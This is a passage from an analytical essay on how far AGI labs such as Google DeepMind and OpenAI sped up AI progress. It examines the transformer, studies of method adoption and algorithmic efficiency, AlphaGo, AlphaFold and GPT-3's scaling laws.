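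Google also had competition. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation system that combined attention with convolutions and also did without a running memory. Kalchbrenner, who had moved to DeepMind, had built a convolutional translator there in 2016. Several other groups had tried letting the words of a sentence attend to one another inside an LSTM. Because so many of the ideas behind it were already in print, the transformer, or something about as good, would very likely have appeared within another year or two without Google's paper.

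Without the AGI labs, the history of the transformer would have been much the same. DeepMind worked on the same problem but contributed none of the components the transformer needed. Before 2017, OpenAI probably affected Google's language research mainly by recruiting Sutskever from it, and Google still invented the transformer eighteen months later.

Google published the transformer paper and the code, and OpenAI then used the design in its first GPT model in 2018. The variant OpenAI chose, which keeps only the half of the network that writes text, came from another Google project, which generated Wikipedia articles. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, and one of them, Łukasz Kaiser, had joined OpenAI.

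### Whose methods the large models use

The transformer could be an exception, so this section also considers the many smaller methods that go into a language model. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced 26 such methods, drawn from a survey of large language models, to the earliest paper that introduced each one. They then checked which of the methods developers had used in the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023.

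Google, not counting DeepMind, originated 14 of the 26 methods, and the ten models used those 14 a total of 55 times. OpenAI originated five, which were used 19 times, about a third as often as Google's. Its main contributions were instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and prompting a model with a few worked examples. Meta originated three methods, which were used 13 times, and DeepMind came next.

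Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that these counts depend on debatable choices. If prompting with examples doesn't count as an innovation, Meta overtakes OpenAI. The transformer paper accounts for three of Google's entries, because the list has separate lines for the general design, its two-part form and its way of marking word order. None of the ten models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI had revealed too little about them. Four of the models came from Google or DeepMind, whose engineers were presumably quicker to adopt methods from inside the company.

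The study also can't be used to compare companies with universities, because it leaves out methods from purely academic teams. These include Adam, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training. The study counts layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, as Google's, although two of the three people who developed it were at the University of Toronto and the third, Hinton, worked for both institutions.

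OpenAI and DeepMind do better on citations. Cottier and colleagues divided the citations to each company's AI papers by the number of people who wrote them, and averaged the results for 2010 to 2023. OpenAI had 96 citations per author, DeepMind 47, the Chinese company SenseTime 37 and Microsoft 26. Per paper, OpenAI averaged 125, DeepMind 91 and the rest of Google 43. These figures may understate both labs' lead, because the database used, OpenAlex, recorded about a quarter as many citations to OpenAI's papers as another database, Semantic Scholar, but about half as many to Google's. Citations are a poor measure of Chinese companies' research, much of which never appears in the journals and conferences that OpenAlex covers. Tencent had more patents than Google or Microsoft, according to a tracker run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

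A high average may mean that a lab makes its researchers more productive, or only that it hires people who would have done well anywhere. OpenAlex, for example, credited OpenAI with the AlexNet paper, which came from Toronto and had 18,199 citations, because a magazine reprinted it in 2017, when Sutskever was at OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues noticed and removed the error, but nobody can make a similar correction for the skills that researchers bring from earlier jobs.

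### How much each method was worth

Counting how often developers use a method gives the transformer the same weight as a slightly better training schedule. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure how much individual methods contributed. They started from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the innovations responsible.

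They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. In a small transformer, they replaced components such as the optimiser and the method of marking word order with older versions, then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but a transformer with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM.

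Some methods were too hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. These included a factor of three for better training data and a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. That brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

They found most of it when they varied the size of the models. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. For both designs the loss *L* fell with compute *C* along a curve of the form

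*L* − 1.9 = *A* · *C*^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable, and *A* is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Setting the two losses equal shows that a transformer needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.067/0.093), or *C*^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with compute *C*. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, therefore grows as *C*^0.28 and roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The measured advantage was about 8 times at an easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one. The curves imply an advantage of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017.

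Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how compute is divided between making a model larger and training it on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. In 2022, DeepMind's Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

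At the compute levels of 2023 the estimated gains are as follows. The shares use logarithms, because the gains multiply.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% | Google |
| Dividing compute as DeepMind recommended | 3.7× | 16% | DeepMind |
| All other methods included | 2.6× | 12% | Many groups |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% | |

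The 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated is still 6.5 times this figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers (which split text into units) or many small innovations may explain the difference.

Google's lead over OpenAI looks much larger here than in the adoption counts, because one Google invention outweighs everything else. DeepMind's 16% is the only large entry for an AGI lab, but it measures the benefit of dropping advice from OpenAI, another AGI lab. The figure also holds only if developers had been following that advice, and for many models nobody outside knows whether they were.

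But the same result means that whoever paid for much larger training runs deserves part of the credit for what looks like better algorithms. With little compute, the transformer gave only about an eightfold gain, and most of the 352-fold gain appeared only in those larger runs. Google published a design that became more valuable with size, and OpenAI was unusually willing to test it at larger sizes.

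Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the field had never replaced the LSTM, a rough estimate is that it would have needed a little over four extra years of growth at that rate to make up for the 352-fold loss of efficiency. Google's own contribution was smaller, because Facebook or a university would probably have replaced the LSTM before long.

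None of these multipliers is precise. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the 2023 figures come from extending the curves to training runs tens of thousands of times larger. If the difference between the two exponents varies by up to 25% in either direction, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years learning to scale them as they have spent on transformers. It is more certain that the transformer and the new division of compute account for most of the measured gain, because this held in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

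### Algorithms since 2023

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Anson Ho, is the source of the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues measured how capability rises with compute among models of the same family, which share a training method, and treated any further rise at the frontier as algorithmic progress. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. The Llama 2 models gave an estimate of fourfold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, and the full range ran from no progress to fiftyfold.

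The method assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this, and Ho and colleagues say they didn't have enough data to test it. If the assumption is wrong, some of the sixfold gain should be credited to the people who bought more chips. Measured progress also depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that one sequence of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two.

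Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithms had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. The compute figures support him. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26. So models improved greatly over three years while the compute for a training run grew less than fivefold.

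Much of that improvement came after pretraining. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data the same way and attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning models.

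Kaplan's account and Gundlach's are compatible, since Gundlach and colleagues studied only pretraining, and only up to 2023. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab may use little compute in the final training run but a great deal in the experiments that show how to do it well. If so, finding new methods now takes a lot of compute, which would make it much harder to repeat what Krizhevsky did with two gaming cards.

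### What universities still contribute

Companies began to build most of the leading models soon after AlexNet. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new PhDs in AI were going into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credited companies with nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

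However, purely academic teams wrote most of the hundreds of thousands of conference papers from 1995 to 2020 that Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) analysed in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) found that purely academic work was still the majority in a newer sample of about 9,000 papers with published code.

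Liang and colleagues also compared the quality of the work. Papers from 2015 by company teams were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be among the most-cited 10%. Company teams also produced 25 state-of-the-art models in 2022, while academic teams produced two. To qualify, a model needed at least 1,000 citations and a place in large projects, which favours companies. Academic papers scored higher on novelty, which the researchers measured by how unusual each paper's combination of references was. In 2020 the median academic score was 2.8 times the median for companies. This is only a rough measure of originality, but academic papers still scored higher after the researchers adjusted for field, team size, seniority and prestige.

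The history of the transformer fits this division of labour. Universities produced AlexNet and attention, and Google combined attention with its own work on translation and had the engineers to turn the result into products. Without the AGI labs, universities would probably have kept supplying ideas, but they could not have built anything like GPT-4. Another company would have had to do that, and it might have been slow to notice the right ideas. Liang and colleagues found that company teams disproportionately cite other company teams, and Bikard's study of twin discoveries suggests the same reluctance to use academic work.

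### Credit when labs stop publishing

Historians can reconstruct the path from AlexNet to the transformer because everyone involved published within months. Such quick, open publication has become much rarer at the frontier. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, design and training method. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back important papers on generative AI for six months. One of its researchers told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

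Even summary statistics are sensitive. When Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November 2026, he conceded that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz). Cotra and Denain (2026) used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders can see from this that something changed at OpenAI, but not which methods were responsible or whether another lab had them first.

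A study like Cottier and colleagues' would therefore give misleading results for today's models. It credits each method to the first paper that describes it, so a university or open-model developer that still publishes would get credit for methods that OpenAI or Anthropic may have used privately for a year. It would also miss any method that no lab has described, even if all of them know it. The published record probably understates what the AGI labs have invented since about 2022, and nobody outside them can say by how much.

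Secrecy also means that several labs may spend money on the same discovery.

The labs still copy one another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists some of the ways Chinese labs keep up with American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, concentrate on techniques that American labs have already shown to work, and buy the same specialised training data at lower prices. Ideas also spread through blog posts, spies and San Francisco house parties. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow American labs so closely. On that estimate, copying saves them about seven months, even though the leading labs publish so little. They would save more time if those labs published their methods. If Google had kept the transformer to itself in 2017, OpenAI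 would have had to wait for a leak or find an equivalent before it could train the first GPT.

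## AlphaGo and AlphaFold: DeepMind against an existing trend

Researchers were measuring progress in Go programs and in protein-structure prediction long before DeepMind worked on either. We can therefore compare DeepMind's results with a trend it had no part in setting, which is impossible for recent language models. DeepMind beat the trend in both fields, by perhaps two years in Go and by more in protein structure. Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaFold directly contributed much to general-purpose AI.

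### Go before AlphaGo

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the one who controls more territory wins. A player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation. It is also hard to write a rule for judging who is ahead. Amateur ranks run from kyu (beginners and average players) up to dan (strong players), and giving the weaker player one extra stone at the start roughly offsets a gap of one rank.

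*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with faster hardware responsible for around half of the gain. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the programs. Their biggest advance was Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out many partly random games from the current position and spends more time on the moves that have led to wins. Rémi Coulom, the French academic behind the program Crazy Stone, helped introduce the method in 2006.

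In 2011 a Japanese program called Zen reached 5 dan on KGS, an online Go server. According to *Computer Go*, an archived Wikipedia article, Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya in 2012 with a four-stone head start, and Crazy Stone beat another professional, Yoshio Ishida, with the same head start in 2013. Just before AlphaGo, top professionals could still give the best programs three stones and win, according to *computer go*, a set of University of Alberta course notes. So progress may have slowed a little by then.

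The next idea was to train a neural network to predict the move an expert would make. Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair had tried this in Toronto in 2008 with a small network, which was right 34.6% of the time. In December 2014 two teams published results from much deeper networks. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), from the University of Edinburgh, reported 44% accuracy. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55%. The second team was Chris Maddison at the University of Toronto, Sutskever, who was by then at Google Brain, and Aja Huang and David Silver at DeepMind. They learned of the Edinburgh work only after finishing their own, so this was another multiple discovery.

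Without looking ahead, the Toronto and Google network played about as well as Pachi, a strong open-source program, when Pachi was limited to 10,000 playouts (games simulated to the end) per move. When Pachi had 100,000, the network won 11% of games. The network clearly needed search as well, and Maddison and colleagues had already built a first version that combined the two.

### How AlphaGo worked

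AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a Monte Carlo tree search (Silver, Huang et al., 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The first, the policy network, takes a board position and assigns each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from KGS games until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to make moves from winning games more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

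The second, the value network, takes a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. It used only one position per game because successive positions are nearly identical and share one result. When DeepMind had trained the network on complete human games, the network had memorised the results instead of learning to judge new positions.

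During a game, the search builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* ∝ *P* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with moves that a strong human might consider, and turns to others if those go badly. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate of it with the result of one fast playout to the end of the game. It then uses that average to update *Q* for every move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most often.

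The policy network reduces the number of moves to examine at each step, and the value network reduces how far ahead the program has to search. The search worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger copy, presumably because human players choose a wider variety of promising moves.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie of China, the world number one, 3–0 in 2017.

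DeepMind also measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed to its playing strength. The ratings below use the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means a 79% chance of winning and corresponds to roughly one amateur rank.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the test | 1929 |
| AlphaGo's search without either network | 1457 |
| AlphaGo with the policy network only | 2416 |
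| AlphaGo with both networks, on one machine with 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| Fan Hui | 2908 |
| AlphaGo with both networks, on many machines with 176 GPUs | 3140 |

On one machine, AlphaGo was about four ranks stronger than Crazy Stone, and the larger version was about five ranks stronger. At the previous rate of one rank a year, that lead would have taken four to five years to gain. The policy network alone put AlphaGo two ranks ahead of Crazy Stone, and other groups already had networks of that kind. The value network, which they did not have, added two more ranks.

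### The nearest rival

Facebook was working on the same problem. Yuandong Tian of Facebook AI Research and Yan Zhu, a student at Rutgers University, had started a program called Darkforest in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained their network to predict the next three moves instead of one. This hardly improved its accuracy on the first move, but made it a much better player. Without any search, their best network won 72.6% of games against Pachi with 100,000 playouts. DeepMind's improved policy network won 85% against a slightly different version of Pachi, so Facebook was close behind at playing without search.

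With tree search and 44 GPUs, Darkforest held a rank of 5 dan on KGS, and with 64 GPUs it came third in a computer tournament in January 2016. Tian and Zhu wrote that it would have come first if a time-management bug hadn't made it lose a winning game against Zen. It was still much weaker than AlphaGo, and it had no value network, judging positions by playouts alone. Tian and Zhu suggested training a second network to evaluate the board in a revision of their paper, but they wrote that revision after DeepMind had announced AlphaGo, so it is impossible to know whether they would have reached the idea independently.

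### How much was hardware and effort?

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argued just before the Lee Sedol match that AlphaGo was less of a leap than it looked. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, he noted that the largest version DeepMind tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs and no GPUs. With a single GPU, AlphaGo's rating fell to 2181, only about one rank above Crazy Stone. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, including experts on computer Go, while rival programs had one or two. He thought people were comparing a small team's best result on a small machine with a large team's best result on a huge one.

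DeepMind's own tests count against the hardware half of this argument. Without its networks, AlphaGo was two ranks weaker than Crazy Stone, even on a machine with more processors. Grace had found that doubling the hardware of earlier Go programs added roughly 100 Elo points, and less as they got stronger. Crazy Stone would therefore have needed about a thousand times the hardware to catch AlphaGo on one machine, even if the gains had never shrunk. More chips helped AlphaGo so much because it had networks that could use them. (The rating of 2181 also comes from a test with two seconds per move, against five in the test that included Crazy Stone, so the comparison is rough.)

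Brundage's claim about effort was better supported. DeepMind had put far more skilled people on Go than anyone before it, and he noted that a group of game-AI experts had agreed about a year earlier that Google or another large organisation could speed up progress by making a serious attempt. He was also right that the surprise was exaggerated. DeepMind said people had thought the feat was at least a decade away, and Coulom had said something similar to *Wired*. But Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in 2011, had predicted superhuman play in four years, and Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most.

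DeepMind probably saved less than the four to five years that the old trend implies, because neural networks were already speeding up progress in other Go programs. Brundage reported that Darkforest had improved by two or three ranks within a few months, and that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly after its developers added neural networks. But rivals could make that gain only once, and they still had to find something like the value network. A reasonable guess is that DeepMind saved about two years.

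### The protein-folding contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, and the teams try to predict those shapes.

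The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. Random predictions get about 20, a prediction with the right overall shape gets about 50, and above 90 even the small details are mostly correct.

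The hardest category, free modelling, is for proteins that don't resemble any known structure. According to a chart DeepMind published in 2020, the winning team's median score in this category was about 40 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered, and 87 in 2020.

Academics had supplied the basic method. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other more likely to survive. Biologists can therefore compare versions of the same protein from many species, find positions that have changed together, and infer which parts of the chain are close to each other. In the years before 2018, several university groups used this co-evolution data to map which pairs of amino acids were in contact, usually defined as less than eight ångströms apart. Other software then searched for a shape that fitted the map.

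In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago used a deep neural network to predict all the contacts in a protein together, which made the predictions much more accurate. A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu published a method that predicted distances instead of yes-or-no contacts. DeepMind had found the same improvement independently, and a few other groups were trying it too, according to *AlphaFold*, an explainer for players of the protein-folding game Foldit.

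### 2018: almost twice the usual pace

DeepMind's first AlphaFold went one step further than Xu. For each pair of amino acids, it predicted a probability for every possible range of distances, and it used all of those probabilities instead of only the most likely range. DeepMind turned them into a smooth mathematical surface whose lowest point was the best guess at the protein's shape, then used a standard procedure to move downhill. The team had started with a much more complicated method and found halfway through the contest that the simple one worked as well.

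Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered the contest with his own method, tried to measure how unusual the result was in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). After about ten years of almost no progress, scores had begun to rise in 2014 and rose sharply in 2016. AlQuraishi took the average improvement over those contests as the normal pace and found that AlphaFold had improved on the 2016 winner by about 1.8 times as much. That is about 3.6 years of progress in two years, which put AlphaFold about 1.6 years ahead of the trend. The second-placed team, Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan, had improved by almost exactly the normal amount.

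AlQuraishi warned readers to take these figures with "a mountainful of salt", because the trend rested on only a few contests and the difficulty of the proteins varies. But another part of his account suggests a similar delay. He thought that combining Xu's better predictions with Zhang's better software for turning predictions into shapes might have rivalled AlphaFold, and that without DeepMind the field might have had to wait until the 2020 contest for that combination. He also noted that academics had made an equally large advance between 2014 and 2016, which got hardly any headlines.

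### 2020, and how quickly a university caught up

AlphaFold 2, an almost completely new system, had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins in the 2020 contest. It gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, while the first AlphaFold had been best on about a third. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi wrote that he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, so by his forecast DeepMind was most of a decade early. The other teams had not fallen behind that forecast, since the next-best team in 2020 was already about as accurate as he had expected the field to be in 2022.

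The forecast is one expert's guess, and he had already underestimated how fast the field could move. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes RoseTTAFold, a system built by David Baker's group at the University of Washington, with accuracy approaching AlphaFold 2's. The paper appeared in July 2021, seven and a half months after the contest results, and the system had been making predictions in a public test since May. DeepMind published its full method and code on the same day as the paper.

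Until then, Baker's group had only DeepMind's conference talk to work from. AlQuraishi complained that the talk had almost no detail, but Baek and colleagues listed five ideas that they took from it:

- Give the network the related sequences from other species directly, not a statistical summary of them.
- Use attention, which links distant parts of the chain more easily than convolution does.
- Process the sequences and the map of distances side by side, passing information back and forth.
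- Refine the positions of the atoms in three dimensions with a network whose results don't depend on which way the protein is facing.
- Train everything together, so that errors in the final shape correct every earlier stage.

They didn't know how DeepMind had fitted these pieces together, so they tried many combinations. A version with two tracks, one for sequences and one for distances, was already considerably better than the group's own contest entry, which had come second. Adding a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which was their own idea, improved it again. RoseTTAFold still scored below AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues thought one possible reason was hardware, since limited memory forced them to train on pieces of proteins no longer than 260 amino acids. DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single prediction. RoseTTAFold took an hour and a half to search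 for related sequences, then about ten minutes on one gaming GPU to make its prediction.

DeepMind was less than eight months ahead of Baker's group. That lead understates its contribution, because Baker's group knew roughly how DeepMind had solved the problem. But the group's success also shows that a university with modest hardware could build such a system once it had the ideas, and some of those ideas, including attention, had academic precedents. In 2018, AlQuraishi and a separate group including John Ingraham both built systems whose parts were all trained together. Without DeepMind, progress would probably have been delayed by several years, but by less than the decade or so that AlQuraishi's forecast implies.

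### What the aim of building AGI contributed

Money alone does not explain these results, since other companies had plenty of it. Facebook could have put twenty people on Go but relied on two. Drug companies had much more to gain from protein structures than Google did, yet AlQuraishi wrote that they had spent virtually nothing on methods for predicting them, which he called an indictment of the industry.

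DeepMind had about ten people working on the first AlphaFold, while the academic researchers competing with them probably numbered in the low hundreds. AlQuraishi thought the academics had wasted much of their advantage in numbers. Groups kept their discoveries secret until each contest, so they shared results only every two years and kept reinventing each other's work. University labs also employed hardly any professional software engineers. He attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement in 2018 to a few simple ideas and the rest to sophisticated engineering. He doubted the team would have found those ideas without the people and computers to test many alternatives quickly.

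Any well-run industrial lab could have had those advantages without wanting to build AGI. IBM, which did not have that aim, had put large teams on the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz-show program Watson. By the time of AlphaGo, Google owned DeepMind and was paying for its hardware, and Google Brain had the skills to attempt the same thing.

DeepMind's aim of building general intelligence probably mattered most in its choice of problems. Hassabis and his colleagues thought games were a good place to develop general learning methods, and they put a large team on Go when Facebook had two people working on it. Protein folding suited their plan to solve intelligence and then use it on everything else, while a business that needed a return within a few years had little reason to start. The aim therefore helps to explain why DeepMind attempted these problems when richer or better-placed organisations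 didn't, though it succeeded because of engineering, concentrated effort and good ideas.

### Did general-purpose AI benefit?

Hassabis argued that AlphaGo's techniques were general, unlike those of Deep Blue, which relied on rules that chess experts helped write. Brundage partly agreed but said that DeepMind had shown "general approaches for building narrow systems". AlphaGo could only play Go, and building it had required human games, some hand-written features and Go experts.

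DeepMind removed much of that dependence within two years. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned entirely from games against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. This answered Brundage's doubt about whether AlphaGo depended on its collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind still had to train a separate network for each game, and the method needed a perfect simulator of the rules, which doesn't exist for most of what people do.

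The language models that followed owed very little to AlphaGo. They used the transformer and learned from text, without a tree search. DeepMind's leaders doubted that making such models bigger would be enough, and kept many of their people on games and science. The closest link came much later, when developers trained reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, somewhat as DeepMind had rewarded winning moves. The basic method of adjusting a network towards actions that earned a reward was much older, and Silver and colleagues credited it to a 1992 paper.

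AlphaFold 2 drew more from general AI research than it contributed, since it used attention, a technique from language processing. Its effect on its own field was enormous. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of drug-discovery methods. Nature's *After AlphaFold* reported that the most successful entries in the 2022 contest all incorporated it. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker. Biology would have advanced more slowly without DeepMind, but it is hard to name a general-purpose model that arrived sooner because of AlphaFold.

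AlphaGo's indirect effects may have been larger. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between those two systems, mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. People who wanted even bigger budgets could cite AlphaGo Zero as a famous success. The matches also drew attention in Asia to AI. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" and noted that the Chinese government published an ambitious national plan for AI less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. Officials must have started drafting the plan before Ke Jie's match, but perhaps after Lee Sedol's.

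## GPT-3: OpenAI's bet on size

GPT-3 is the best evidence that an AGI lab sped up AI. This language model was ten times as large as any earlier model of its kind when OpenAI described it in May 2020. It combined Google's transformer with a training method that Google researchers had tried in 2015, so OpenAI's main contribution was to make a known kind of system much bigger. Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook could all have afforded to do the same but hadn't, and people disagree about how long they would have waited without GPT-3.

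### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Pretraining requires no human labels, because the text that the model learns to predict contains the right answers. Developers then adapt the model to a particular task. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google described this approach in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015). They trained one network to predict or reproduce text, then used it as the starting point for another that sorted texts into categories.

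OpenAI did much the same with a transformer in June 2018. GPT-1 had 12 layers and about 117 million parameters, and OpenAI trained it further on labelled examples for each task. Four months later Google published BERT, whose largest version had about 340 million parameters and did better on many of the same tests. According to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success set off a "gold rush" towards ever larger language models. So a race for size was already under way two years before GPT-3, though OpenAI had helped to start it.

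GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. OpenAI tested what it could do without further training. It showed some ability at many tasks but did most of them badly. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into Google, it got 4% right.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters (175 billion). It was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers tested GPT-3 by writing each task into its prompt, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and letting it continue the text, without changing its parameters between tasks.

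GPT-3 correctly answered 14.6% of Natural Questions without examples and 29.9% with them. Google's T5, which had extra training on such questions, did better, at 36.6%. But on TriviaQA, a quiz, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and T5 scored 60.5%. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, compared with 68.0% for the previous best, Microsoft's Turing-NLG.

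Some of the improvement came from a better way of posing the question rather than from size. With examples in its prompt, a version of GPT-3 with just 2.7 billion parameters also beat Turing-NLG on LAMBADA, although Turing-NLG was six times larger. But the same examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. A lab that experimented only with small models could easily have concluded that examples didn't help.

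### What the scaling laws stated

OpenAI had a forecast before it trained GPT-3. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how a model's loss depends on its size, its data and its training compute. They had trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. As long as only one of the three quantities was in short supply, the loss *L* followed a simple curve:

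*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

*L*(*D*) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095

*L*(*C*) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The exponents are small, so reducing the loss takes large increases in scale. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. The 117-fold increase from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's multiplies the loss by 117^(−0.076), or 0.70, a reduction of 30%.

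The curves were useful because they were regular. They held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the largest models showed no sign of departing from the trend. The model's shape hardly mattered. When Kaplan and McCandlish's team changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. A lab could therefore improve a model by making it larger, without waiting for a new idea.

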